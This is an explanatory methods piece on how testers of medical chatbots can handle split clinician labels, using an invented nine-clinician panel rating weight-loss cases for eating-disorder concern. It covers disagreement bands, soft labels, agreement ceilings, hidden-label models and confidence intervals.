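A panel of nine is in "disagreement" when at least three experts rate the case 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. Panels of 11 to 13 need four at each end, and panels of 14 to 16 need five. For example, ratings of 1, 2, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 have a median of 7, which would normally make the procedure appropriate. The case is instead uncertain because four experts rated it 1 to 3 and five rated it 7 to 9.

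The rule is sensitive to where the scale is cut. Fitch and colleagues give an example with 12 experts, of whom six rated a case 1 to 3, four rated it 6 and two rated it above 6. The panel is plainly divided, but this doesn't count as disagreement under the standard rule because only two ratings are in the top third of the scale. It does count under a newer measure, which defines disagreement as a distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings that exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 2.35 when the midpoint of those two percentiles is 5, and it rises by 1.5 for every point the midpoint is from 5. In the example, the distance is 3.7 and the threshold is 3.63, so the case only just qualifies.

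Testers can apply a similar rule to yes-or-no votes by requiring at least three votes on each side. On the invented panel, this puts losses of 5, 6, 7 and 8% in the band. Only one clinician is concerned at 4%, and all but one are at 10%. The ladder has no 9% case, so the upper edge is somewhere between 8 and 10%. The woman with the 11.6% loss is above the band, and her case keeps the label "concerning".

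Unlike a yes-or-no vote, the nine-point scale can show that clinicians agree a case is uncertain, as when all nine answer 5. If all nine would have answered 6, a yes-or-no question might produce a unanimous vote for concern, which would keep the case out of the band even though nobody felt sure about it. Testers who want a band should therefore use the nine-point scale. They should also ask anyone who answers 5 to explain, because under the RAND/UCLA instructions a 5 can mean either that benefits and harms are about equal or that the rater can't judge the patient described. More information might help only the raters who can't judge the patient.

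### Why use disagreement at all

A band based on disagreement reflects what would happen to a real person. Someone who asked several members of the invented panel about a 7% weight loss would get different answers. If testers turned the five-to-four vote into a hard label (a single yes-or-no label made from the votes by a fixed rule), they would mark a chatbot wrong for agreeing with four of the nine clinicians.

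The band also avoids false precision. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses specialists who classify bone marrow cells to diagnose a blood cancer. He argues that when two of them disagree about a borderline cell, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. A majority vote hides that the cell was borderline. The same seems true of "significant weight loss", for which clinicians have even less of a written standard.

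There is also a little evidence that experts disagree more where research is weaker. Fitch and colleagues cite an American study that compared three panels on each of two procedures. The panels agreed less about hysterectomy than about operations to restore blood flow to the heart, for which the evidence was much stronger. The study covered only two procedures, but its result gives some support to using disagreement as a substitute for missing outcome research.

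### Splits caused by missing facts

Two clinicians may disagree about a 7% weight loss because one pictures a teenager who has stopped eating lunch and the other pictures a middle-aged man following his doctor's advice. They disagree in that case because the description is incomplete, and medicine may have a settled answer for each person. HealthBench's physicians also disagreed more often when a conversation lacked information.

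Fitch and colleagues treat this as a fault in the list of cases. In their example, a panel rates patients with "mild angina", which covers two grades of chest pain. If some experts are thinking of one grade and some of the other, the moderator splits the category and the panel rates each grade separately. Testers can do the same by writing several more detailed versions of a case on which clinicians disagree. The practitioners Dimitropoulos and colleagues interviewed considered heart rate, blood pressure, body temperature, changes in skin and hair, mood, dissatisfaction with the body, and behaviour such as vomiting or excessive exercise. A chatbot's user could report some of these but is unlikely to know others, so testers should start with facts that a user could give if asked.

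Adding facts shows why the panel split, but it doesn't change the original case. If eight clinicians are concerned about the teenager and one about the middle-aged man, a chatbot given only "I've lost 7%" could still be talking to either. Testers should keep the short case in the band, note which fact is missing, and label the fuller versions separately. It would be unfair to score the chatbot's reply to the short case against a label based on facts it wasn't given.

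### Whose disagreement counts

The band also depends on who is on the panel. In the version of the invented panel where the specialists were strictest and the physicians most lenient, the votes inside the band divide as follows:

| Weight lost | Specialists concerned | Dietitians concerned | Physicians concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 6% | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
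| 7% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 8% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

At 5% and 8%, clinicians in the same profession all agree. If the testers had recruited nine clinicians from one profession, with the same mix of personal cut-offs as the three here, the borderline band would have contained only the 4% case if they were specialists, the 6% and 7% cases if they were dietitians, and the 10% case if they were physicians, with no overlap between the three bands.

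Nobody has properly compared real professions on such numbers, so they may not differ this much. But they might, which is a reason to report votes by profession as well as in total. Fitch and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which cardiologists might rate a procedure highly appropriate while heart surgeons rate it highly inappropriate, and they want the moderator to raise the split in the discussion. Clearer wording may remove the split if the professions are answering different questions. If they still disagree on the same question, the case belongs in the borderline band, and readers should know that the split is between professions.

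### Too few clinicians

A small panel can split by chance even when most clinicians agree. If 90% of all clinicians would call a case concerning, two chosen at random will still disagree about it 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Chance can also hide real disagreement. If clinicians are evenly divided, two chosen at random will agree half the time, and when they do, the case will look settled.

The next table shows how often a case would enter the band, depending on the share of all clinicians who would call it concerning. With two clinicians, any disagreement puts the case in the band. With nine, the rule requires at least three votes on each side, and with fifteen, it requires at least five.

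| True share concerned | Two clinicians | Nine clinicians | Fifteen clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 82% | 88% |
| 70% | 42% | 53% | 48% |
| 80% | 32% | 26% | 16% |
| 90% | 18% | 5% | 1% |

With two clinicians, many cases enter the band by chance. A panel of nine is much more reliable for cases with true shares near 0% or 100%, but a case with a true share of 70% has a roughly even chance of entering the band even with fifteen clinicians. The rule's cutoff is near 70%, and adding clinicians can't reliably place a case at the cutoff on one side of it.

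If five of nine clinicians vote one way, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 27% to 81%. Testers should publish the votes with the band so that nobody mistakes its edges for exact values. On a ladder, they can also check each vote against the neighbouring steps. For example, a three-to-six vote at 5% is more believable if the votes at 4% and 6% fit the same rising pattern.

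### When clinicians agree and are wrong

A larger panel does not protect against an error that all its members share, such as overlooking a restrictive eating disorder in a heavier patient. If all nine clinicians miss the illness, a rule based on disagreement leaves the case out of the borderline band.

Nutter and colleagues cite research in which people with atypical anorexia nervosa waited about ten months longer for a diagnosis than people with the low-weight form, often because clinicians misdiagnosed or dismissed them. Recruiting more specialists may not solve the problem, since *The impact of weight and race on perceptions of anorexia nervosa* cites evidence of weight bias among specialists too.

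Clinicians are also likely to share an error about small weight losses. In *Clinicians' confidence in diagnosing atypical anorexia nervosa*, clinicians read about a patient whose weight was normal or high after a 5% loss. They did not clearly favour atypical anorexia nervosa over "unspecified eating disorder", which, according to the paper, clinicians tend to regard as less serious. If they thought a 5% loss made the illness milder, the available research would mostly contradict them.

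Forney, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Defining "significant weight loss" in atypical anorexia nervosa*, used data on 1,640 women and 794 men from a population study and defined the condition by a weight loss of 5%, then 10%, then 15%. At the 5% and 10% cut-offs, women and men with the condition had more eating disorder symptoms and distress than three other groups: people without an eating disorder, people who had lost weight but lacked the characteristic worries about weight and shape, and people who had the worries but hadn't lost weight. Forney and colleagues conclude that even a 5% loss, *combined with those worries*, may identify a group with a clinically significant eating disorder. According to Hebebrand (2024), in *Premorbid body weight predicts weight loss*, the study did not show that symptoms or distress differed between the groups defined by the three cut-offs.

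Herb Neff, Buta and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing probable atypical anorexia nervosa from weight loss alone*, tested the same three cut-offs in 882 American military veterans. The 5% cut-off best predicted dietary restraint (deliberate efforts to eat less), although *Clinicians' confidence in diagnosing atypical anorexia nervosa* notes that the three differed little. The veterans with probable atypical anorexia nervosa otherwise resembled those who had negative thoughts about weight and appearance without the weight loss. Herb Neff and colleagues conclude that such thoughts may signal a need for treatment whether or not someone has lost weight.

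In *DSM-5 unspecified feeding and eating disorders in adolescents* (2015), Wade and O'Shea examined 699 adolescent female twins, each assessed three times. Removing the weight-loss requirement identified additional adolescents who were as severely ill and distressed as those with recognised eating disorders.

These studies don't support having a chatbot flag every 5% weight loss. Everyone the researchers classed as having atypical anorexia nervosa had disturbed thoughts about weight as well as weight loss. Comparing them with people who had only lost weight is partly circular, because the thoughts that define the first group are also symptoms of an eating disorder. Comparing them with people who had only the thoughts is a fairer test of what weight loss adds, but the results are mixed. Forney and colleagues found that those who had also lost weight were worse off, while Herb Neff and colleagues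 found little difference except in restraint.

The veterans' figures also suggest that the weight-loss number, by itself, is weak evidence of the thoughts. In the sample, 12% had probable atypical anorexia nervosa, 16.3% had the weight loss only, 23.6% had the thoughts only and 48.1% had neither. This means 35.6% of all the veterans had the thoughts (12 + 23.6), compared with 42.4% of those with the weight loss (12 out of 28.3). Learning about the weight loss would have raised a clinician's estimate by only about seven percentage points.

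The weight losses in these studies differ from those chatbot users report. Hebebrand says that Forney and colleagues measured loss from a person's highest lifetime weight. That would include someone who is 5% below a peak she reached twenty years ago, whose situation differs from that of a user who has lost 5% in five weeks. The studies also measured how ill people were, not whether anyone benefited when a clinician or a chatbot raised a concern. So nobody can yet draw the outcome-based band for weight loss, the range where raising a concern and not raising it are equally good.

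Testers can still use studies to correct a panel on particular cases. If a user reports losing 5% of her weight and says she is terrified of regaining it and thinks about her body all day, the evidence supports the label "concerning", even if the panel is split or unanimously dismisses the case. If she reports only the weight loss, the same studies give testers no grounds for overruling a panel that isn't worried.

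One objection to overruling the panel is that it replaces nine opinions with the testers' own reading of the literature. The RAND/UCLA method reduces this problem by giving every expert the same review of the evidence before the first rating. The organisers of a European panel on gastrointestinal endoscopy also presented a short summary before the experts discussed and re-rated each part of the list. Testers could show their panel the findings on small weight losses, including contrary findings, and ask for new votes. If the panel still unanimously dismisses a case that the evidence suggests is serious, testers should publish the disagreement between the votes and the evidence and report the chatbot's score under both labels.

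They can also include a few cases whose answer doesn't depend on the panel, such as a waking heart rate below 40 in someone malnourished, which the Royal College of Psychiatrists puts in its red column. A panel that gets these wrong has a serious problem. Getting them right is weaker evidence that the panel is reliable, because clinicians can recognise an emergency and still share a mistaken view of a 5% weight loss.

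### Discussion that resolves a split and discussion that hides it

Testers often settle split labels by *adjudication*, in which the clinicians discuss the case or a senior colleague decides. This can correct errors. If two members of the invented panel misread "7%" as "7 kg", they will probably change their votes when someone points it out. But a chair could also persuade four doubtful colleagues to join the majority without offering any new facts. Either discussion could end in a unanimous vote, and a dataset that stores only the final label would not show whether votes changed because an error was corrected or because the chair was persuasive.

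Fitch and colleagues call disagreement among experts "artifactual" when it comes from fatigue or misunderstanding, and "real" when the experts disagree about the medicine. Their second round is meant to separate the two, and they tell moderators to stress that nobody has to reach consensus. By contrast, consensus conferences such as those run by the US National Institutes of Health continue until the participants agree on a written statement, which is reasonable for producing advice but not for finding borderline cases.

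The moderator can also influence whether disagreement lasts through the meeting. Fitch and colleagues advise against asking dissenters why they rated a case differently. A neutral question, such as how they would approach this patient, puts less pressure on them to conform. Fitch and colleagues also note that general practitioners may be reluctant to speak at first on a panel of mostly specialists. On a panel about eating disorders, a family doctor might give way to a specialist who sounds certain, and the disagreement would disappear for a reason unrelated to the user.

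Testers can guard against this by having clinicians vote privately after the discussion and give a reason for every changed vote. Good reasons include "I had assumed she was an adult" and "I didn't know about that study". A case should stay in the band if its votes changed mainly because "the others seemed sure", which is not a good reason.

### A procedure for drawing the band

The following procedure adapts the RAND/UCLA method to chatbot testing. Its main addition is a round of fuller cases before anyone meets.

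1. **Rate alone.** At least nine clinicians, with several from each profession, rate every case from 1 to 9 for whether the chatbot should raise a concern. They also write down any fact they had to assume. Testers keep these ratings permanently.
2. **Supply missing facts.** For each case that is uncertain under the RAND/UCLA rule, testers write fuller versions using the facts that clinicians most often assumed. They also provide a short summary of any relevant outcome research.
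3. **Rate again.** The clinicians rate the fuller versions, still alone. Any version that now has a clear rating gets a hard label, and the short original stays in the band with a note of what it lacked.
4. **Discuss what is still split.** A moderator looks for misreadings and for differences between professions. Afterwards the clinicians vote privately and explain any changes.
5. **Keep the remainder.** Cases that are still uncertain form the rest of the band, and testers publish the ratings by profession, before and after discussion.

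Suppose the 7% case goes through these steps. Clinicians say they had to guess the woman's age, how quickly she lost the weight and how she felt about it, so the testers write three versions. In the first, she is 30, lost the weight in ten weeks and dreads regaining it, and eight of the nine clinicians rate it 7 or higher. In the second, she lost it over a year on her doctor's advice and is content, and eight rate it 3 or lower. Both versions leave the band. In the third, she lost it in ten weeks, feels well and wants to lose a little more before a wedding. Four clinicians rate this version 7 or higher and four rate it 3 or lower. After an hour's discussion, only one has changed their rating. This version stays in the band because the clinicians now know the same facts and still disagree about what a chatbot should do.

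## Computing miss and false-alarm rates from split labels

The 7% case with the planned wedding stays in the borderline band, but testers still have to decide how to count it when they score a chatbot. They can label it either concerning or not concerning, leave it out, or count it partly as each. That choice can change the score more than a real difference between two chatbots would.

An invented chatbot flags every reported weight loss of 8% or more and no smaller loss. Of the ten cases that the nine invented clinicians judged, it flags the losses of 8, 10, 12, 15 and 20% and does not flag those of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7%.

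### One chatbot under five rules

| Rule for the labels | Cases that count as concerning | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (five votes or more) | 7% and above | 1/6 = 17% | 0/4 = 0% |
| Any vote for concern | 4% and above | 4/9 = 44% | 0/1 = 0% |
| Unanimous concern | 12% and above | 0/3 = 0% | 2/7 = 29% |
| Band from 5 to 8% removed | 10% and above | 0/4 = 0% | 0/2 = 0% |
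| Soft labels | Every case, in proportion to its votes | 13/54 = 24% | 4/36 = 11% |

The chatbot never changes, yet its miss rate runs from 0 to 44%.

Under the majority rule, the chatbot's only error is the 7% case, where the panel voted five to four. If one of the five clinicians in the majority had voted the other way, the chatbot would have had a perfect score.

The strictest clinician decides every label under the "any vote" rule, and the most lenient one does under the unanimous rule. Both rules become more extreme as a panel grows, because a larger panel is more likely to include someone unusually strict or lenient. Testers therefore shouldn't compare scores under either rule between panels of different sizes. The unanimous rule is still useful because no clinician on the panel would excuse a chatbot for missing any of its three concerning cases.

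Removing the band gives the chatbot a perfect score, but almost any sensible chatbot would get one too. None of the remaining cases has a loss between 4% and 10%, so chatbots that started flagging at 5, 6, 7, 8 or 10% would all score the same.

### What soft labels measure

A *soft label* is the vote share used as the label. The 7% case has a soft label of 5/9, so it counts as five ninths of a concerning case and four ninths of a non-concerning one.

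- Soft miss rate = the sum of vote shares over the cases the chatbot did not flag, divided by the sum of vote shares over all cases.
- Soft false-alarm rate = the sum of (1 − vote share) over the cases the chatbot flagged, divided by the sum of (1 − vote share) over all cases.

Because every case has nine votes, counting votes is easier than adding fractions. The panel cast 54 votes for concern, and 0 + 1 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 13 of them were on cases the chatbot did not flag. It cast 36 votes against concern, and 3 + 1 = 4 of them were on cases the chatbot flagged.

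The soft miss rate is therefore the chance that the chatbot failed to flag a case, given that a randomly drawn vote on that case was for concern. When the chatbot is scored against each of the nine clinicians separately, its miss rate ranges from 0% for the four most lenient to 44% for the strictest, with an average of 18%. The soft rate is higher, at 24%, because strict clinicians cast more votes for concern and so carry more weight in it. Testers should say whether they report the soft rate or the average.

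The best possible chatbot would still score above zero on soft labels. A chatbot that followed the majority on every case would start flagging at 7%. It would miss the 8 votes for concern about smaller losses, a miss rate of 15%, and raise false alarms against 8 of the 36 votes against concern, a false-alarm rate of 22%. A chatbot can reach a soft miss rate of zero only by flagging everything from 4% up, which raises its false-alarm rate to 75%. A reader who compares this chatbot's 24% miss rate with zero will think it much worse than it is.

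Soft labels also need a fairly large panel. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested how many raters a model needs when it learns from vote shares. With three raters per item, models reached about 81% of their eventual score for matching the overall spread of votes, but only 51% for telling contested items from settled ones. The two percentages did not meet until there were 50 raters per item. Training a model differs from scoring one, but the result suggests that nine votes give a fair average and a rougher picture of which cases are contested.

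### The agreement ceiling

No chatbot can agree with every clinician when the clinicians disagree with one another, so testers need to know the highest possible score. A chatbot gets that score by siding with the larger group on each case. On the invented panel, those groups have 9, 8, 6, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9, 9 and 9 members, for a total of 74 out of 90 votes. The *agreement ceiling*, the highest expected agreement with a randomly chosen panel member, is therefore 82.2%. The chatbot sides with the smaller group only at 7%, where it loses one vote, so its agreement is 73/90, or 81.1%.

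This ceiling is higher than the 74% rate at which the clinicians agreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas describe physician disagreement as setting a structural ceiling on performance in HealthBench, where two graders split on 22.5% of items. But a chatbot may be able to score above the graders' 77.5% agreement rate. The ceiling could be anywhere from 77.5% to 87%, because two graders per item are too few to show whether the splits come from items that divide physicians evenly or from occasional dissent on every item.

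A chatbot can therefore agree with clinicians more than they agree with one another just by giving moderate answers, without knowing anything they don't. This matters for a popular kind of score that divides one of these levels of agreement by the other.

Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, propose such a score. They collected 360 medical dialogues. In half, two experts acted out a script, and in the other half, an actor talked with a language model playing the doctor. Seven resident physicians and eight language models read every dialogue and gave up to three diagnoses for each. A separate program judged whether two differently worded diagnoses meant the same thing, with 98% accuracy on test pairs. The score is the model's average agreement with the physicians divided by the physicians' average agreement with one another, so a score above 1 means the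 model agrees with the physicians more than they agree with each other.

For the top diagnosis, DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.15 and GPT-4o 1.13, while Llama-405B and two other models scored 0.88. Kopanichuk and colleagues conclude that the best models match or exceed expert consensus. On yes-or-no labels, their score reduces to percentage agreement, so we can also calculate it for the invented panel. The chatbot scores 81.1/74.4 = 1.09, although it is just a rule that flags at 8%. The DeepSeek result may reflect real diagnostic skill, but a score slightly above 1 doesn't establish that.

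They also offer an "optimistic" version, which divides the model's agreement with the physician it matches most closely by the agreement between the two physicians who differ most. A score above 1 is supposed to qualify the model as one of the experts. On the invented panel, the strictest and most lenient clinicians agree on 4 of 10 cases. A chatbot that never flagged anything would agree with the most lenient clinician on 7 of 10, score 1.75 and qualify. Testers should use the average version, which gives the same chatbot a score of 0.54.

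Comparing the chatbot directly with a single clinician avoids some of this. Testers hold out one clinician, then score both her and the chatbot against the rest. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses this leave-one-out design with three dermatologists. It also shows how a labelling requirement can change which cases are tested. Of 318 cases that all three dermatologists found gradable, only 78 had labels complete enough to use, and the dermatologists were less confident on those than on the 240 left out. Holding out a clinician can also create a tie. With nine clinicians, holding out one of the five who worried about a 7% loss leaves the other eight split four to four.

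### Scoring at each level of agreement

The same 82.2% is also how often a panel member, on average, matches the panel's majority labels. The chatbot matches 9 of the 10, so a report that used majority labels would show the chatbot at 90% and clinicians at 82%.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an expert picks the majority answer as often as her colleagues do. If three out of five doctors favour an answer, another doctor has a 60% chance of choosing it, so her expected accuracy on such cases is 60%. Her chance of scoring 80% or more on 100 of them is about 1 in 60,000. When nine in ten doctors agree, that chance rises to 99%.

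They tested the assumption on the evaluation set of CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had labelled each of the 500 X-rays, and three others had read them separately. When the five had split three to two, the other three matched the majority 63% of the time, averaged across findings. When all five had agreed, the other three matched them 95% of the time.

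The more useful result concerns the models. The table gives accuracy in spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Agreement among the five radiologists | X-rays | Three other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| Four of five | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| All five | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The models look nearly as good as the radiologists on the contested X-rays, but they are 26 points behind on the X-rays with an agreed answer. A test made up mostly of contested cases would have hidden this serious weakness.

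Some of the other evidence is weaker. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 nearly matched the radiologists' F1 score across all 500 X-rays (0.66 against 0.68) but fell far behind on the 162 unanimous ones (0.35 against 0.70). F1 combines the share of real findings caught with the share of reported findings that are real. Only about six of the unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so that second comparison depends on a few images. Elangovan and colleagues also analysed around 200,000 mammograms, where the gap between human and AI accuracy grew from 25 points on split cases to 42 on agreed ones. They had no independent doctor to test, so they simulated one by drawing from the same votes that made the labels, which guaranteed the simulated doctor a perfect score on agreed cases.

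They also say that expected accuracy on three-to-two cases is 60% for both humans and machines. That holds for a machine that answers like a typical expert, but one that had learned to predict the majority could score far higher against majority labels. It would still agree with only 60% of the individual doctors.

Chatbot testers should separate the cases by vote before calculating anything. On the invented panel, the chatbot matches the majority on all six cases outside the band and on three of the four inside it. Tossing a coin for each of those four cases would match the majority on at least three of them 31% of the time, so the result inside the band provides almost no evidence about the chatbot's judgment.

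### Treating the label itself as uncertain

A majority label is the same whether clinicians voted five to four or nine to none, even though a five-to-four vote is weak evidence about what most clinicians think. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single label with many possible ones. A statistical model uses the votes on a case to generate 1,000 plausible versions of what a full population of experts would say. The share of versions with the same leading answer shows how certain the label is, and the tester scores the AI against all the versions.

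If testers start with no view about the share of clinicians who would worry, a five-to-four yes-or-no vote implies a 62% chance that most clinicians would. The chance rises to 83% for a six-to-three vote and 99% for eight to one. On this basis, the invented chatbot's expected accuracy is 86% against the true majority of clinicians, compared with the 90% it scored against the panel's majority.

Stutz and colleagues applied the method to photographs of skin conditions. For each case, dermatologists had ranked the likely diagnoses from 419 possible conditions. The leading diagnosis was well short of certain in at least a quarter of the cases. A classifier was counted as correct if its three best guesses included the leading diagnosis. Its accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable versions of the labels. The usual method, which fixes one label per case,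 typically overestimated accuracy.

In one case, six dermatologists examined the same skin mark, and their rankings put a harmless growth of blood vessels and a melanoma close together at the top. One classifier included both in its three guesses. Another left out the melanoma, and its guesses were right in 52% or 70% of the label versions, depending on the statistical model, whereas a single label would have marked them either right or wrong.

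Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk made the labels more certain on average, but many cases stayed uncertain. A coarser label, such as "concerning", will probably reduce the disagreement but not remove it.

The method needs a setting for how far to trust the experts. Stutz and colleagues couldn't find a correct value, so they report results across a range of settings. They also assume that each expert answers independently of the others, given the true spread of opinion. If the nine invented clinicians share a habit, such as discounting weight loss in heavier people, every simulated version of the labels will contain it.

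### Inferring a hidden true label

Another family of methods assumes that a split vote conceals a right answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of individual observers from patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. For a panel, the model gives each case a hidden true label and each clinician her own miss rate and false-alarm rate. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two steps of the calculation:

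1. From the current error rates, work out the probability that each case is truly concerning.
2. From those probabilities, recalculate every clinician's error rates and the overall share of concerning cases.

A computer repeats the steps until the figures stop changing. Suppose three clinicians each catch 90% of truly concerning cases and wrongly flag 20% of the others, and half of all cases are concerning. For one case, two clinicians vote that it is concerning and one votes that it isn't. If the case is concerning, the probability of those votes is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. If it isn't, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The chance that the case is concerning is therefore 0.081/(0.081 + 0.032), or 72%.

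When its assumptions hold, the Dawid-Skene method recovers correct labels more often than majority voting does. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated raters of mixed skill, with three raters labeling each item. Majority voting recovered the correct label 85.4% of the time and Dawid-Skene 88.7%. When the raters made more errors on one kind of item than the other, the figures were 79.4% and 88.1%. But every item in the simulation had a correct label, and it is doubtful that a borderline case such as a 7% weight loss has one.

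The multiplication in the example also assumes that the clinicians err independently. If the two who voted for concern trained together and always vote alike, their two votes count as one. The probabilities become 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the chance that the case is concerning falls from 72% to 36%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a similar example with three AI raters, two of them alike. Assuming independence produces the wrong label there, even though each rater's error rates are correct.

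Clinicians can make the same mistakes because they learn from the same guidelines and see similar patients, and because some cases mislead nearly everyone. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined images of skin lesions that both neural networks and expert dermatologists tended to get wrong. On these images, dermatologists' agreement with the correct label was 0.08, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.61 on ordinary images. Their agreement with one another fell much less, from 0.456 to 0.275. The two measures use different versions of kappa, but they suggest that the dermatologists were partly making the same mistakes. If eight clinicians on a panel overlook an eating disorder in a heavier patient and one notices it, the Dawid-Skene method would tend to lower its accuracy estimate for the one who noticed.

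On the invented panel, the method's result also depends on which labels it starts from. If it starts from the majority labels, the clinician whose personal cut-off is 7% matches them exactly, so the method gives her an error rate of zero and treats her answers as certain. It then stops, with no uncertainty about a case that split the panel five to four. If it starts from any other panel member's labels, it stops at those labels, again with no uncertainty. Among these solutions, the one that fits the votes best puts the true cut-off at 10%, which overrules the majority at both 7% and 8%. The chatbot's miss rate would then be 0/4 and its false-alarm rate 1/6, the reverse of its score against the majority labels. Ten cases are far too few to estimate so many error rates, but adding cases to the same ladder wouldn't help, because each consistent clinician would still match her own cut-off perfectly.

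A variant called GLAD also estimates how difficult each case is, so it can allow for errors that cluster in the middle of a ladder. It still assumes that each case has one true answer. If clinicians disagreed about whether a chatbot should comment on a wedding diet, GLAD would count their disagreement as error on a hard case.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that testers can correct an average of clinicians' labels without assuming the clinicians are independent, if they know each clinician's error rates from another source and those rates are the same for every kind of case. The second condition is hard to meet here. Testers could measure clinicians' error rates on emergencies with a settled answer, but a clinician who never misses a heart rate of 38 may still be unreliable on a 7% loss.

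The hidden-label method is most useful for questions that have a factual answer, such as whether a user's message states an age. It is a poor way to decide how to classify numbers in the borderline band.

### When misses cost more than false alarms

All the rules so far weight misses and false alarms equally. Gitau points out that catching cases takes priority in screening, while doctors confirming an existing suspicion may weigh the two errors differently. A chatbot that talks to the public is closer to screening, since its flag leads at most to a conversation or an appointment.

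If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, a chatbot should flag when the chance of concern is above 1/(*k* + 1). That threshold is 50% when the two are equally bad, 25% when a miss is three times as bad, and the 10% mentioned earlier when it is nine times as bad. The totals below use vote shares as the chances of concern and count each vote that the chatbot contradicts as one error.

| Chatbot flags from | Missed votes for concern | False alarms | Cost if equal | Cost if a miss counts 3 | Cost if a miss counts 9 |
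|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 27 | 27 | 27 | **27** |
| 5% | 1 | 19 | 20 | **22** | 28 |
| 6% | 4 | 13 | 17 | 25 | 49 |
| 7% | 8 | 8 | **16** | 32 | 80 |
| 8% | 13 | 4 | 17 | 43 | 121 |
| 10% | 19 | 1 | 20 | 58 | 172 |

When misses and false alarms count equally, the chatbot that flags from 8% is almost the best available. When a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, this chatbot's weighted error is more than four times that of the best one.

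These totals treat the vote share as the chance that the person needs help, which may be a poor estimate. If one clinician in nine is worried, it doesn't follow that one such user in nine is ill. The clinicians may also have considered the harms of misses and false alarms when they voted. A specialist who votes for concern at 5% may think illness is unlikely but a miss would be very harmful, and weighting her vote by nine would then count that harm twice. Testers who plan to apply their own weights should ask the panel how likely the person is to have an eating disorder, instead of whether the case is "concerning".

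The total penalty for errors also depends on how common concerning cases are. Suppose 5% of real conversations are concerning and the soft rates of 24% and 11% apply. Out of 1,000 conversations, the chatbot would miss 12 of the 50 concerning ones and raise 106 false alarms among the other 950. If each miss counts as much as nine false alarms, the misses add up to 108, about the same as the false alarms. If only 1% of conversations were concerning, false alarms would make up most of the total. Rates from a ladder full of difficult cases won't carry over neatly to everyday use, but the calculation shows why testers need to estimate how many users are at risk before deciding how heavily to weight misses against false alarms.

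Rare positives also make most flags wrong, even those from a careful judge. Elangovan and colleagues calculate that if 1% of cases are positive and an expert agrees with the majority 90% of the time, only 8% of the expert's positive calls will match the majority label.

### Intervals for few cases and few clinicians

The rates in the first table are imprecise because they are based on very few cases. By the standard exact method, the miss rate of 1/6 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 64%. The false-alarm rate once the band is removed, 0/2, has an interval of 0% to 84%.

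Those intervals account for the small number of cases but treat the labels as fixed. Nine other clinicians would have produced different labels, so testers need a bootstrap that resamples both the clinicians and the cases.

For the invented chatbot's soft miss rate of 24%, an approximation to this procedure gives the following standard errors, which measure how far the rate typically moves from one draw to another:

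- 6 percentage points if only the clinicians vary
- 13 points if only the cases vary
- 15 points if both vary

The 95% interval therefore runs from about zero to a little over half. With 100 cases in the same mix, the standard error would fall to about 7 points. Adding more cases could not bring it below 6 points, because the panel would still have only nine members. Redrawing the cases makes sense if they represent a wider range of conversations, but testers who care only about these ten steps should redraw only the clinicians.

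Multiplying cases by raters and treating the product as the sample size is a common mistake. In *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction*, ten human readers diagnosed 23 patients from radiology reports. The paper gives their accuracy as 86.5%, with a confidence interval from 81.5 to 90.3%. Despite "Cluster-Adjusted" in the title, this is the interval that Wilson's standard formula gives for 230 independent readings. There were only 23 patients, and readers tend to get the same ones wrong, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

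Testers comparing two chatbots should calculate the difference between their rates in each bootstrap round. Because both chatbots face the same cases and clinicians, much of the uncertainty cancels out, and the difference may be reliable even when their separate intervals overlap widely.

### What a report should contain

Testers should choose their rule before they see the chatbot's replies, since otherwise they can pick whichever row of the first table looks best. A report on the invented chatbot might then read:

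| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Test | 10 cases; 9 clinicians, 3 from each of three professions |
| Main rule | Majority label; cases with at least three votes on each side form the band |
| Agreed cases | Missed 0 of 4 concerning; flagged 0 of 2 not concerning |
| Cases in the band | Flagged 1 of 4 (the 8% loss); soft miss rate 12/18 = 67%, soft false-alarm rate 3/18 = 17% |
| Agreement with a random clinician | 81.1%, with a ceiling of 82.2% |
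| All cases, majority labels | Missed 1 of 6; flagged 0 of 4 |
| All cases, soft labels | Miss rate 24% (interval from about 0 to just over 50%); false-alarm rate 11% |

The row for the band shows that the chatbot tends to stay silent when clinicians are divided, a pattern not visible in the overall rates. Readers who worry more about misses can take this into account. Finding out whether the chatbot says anything useful in those cases requires grading its full replies.

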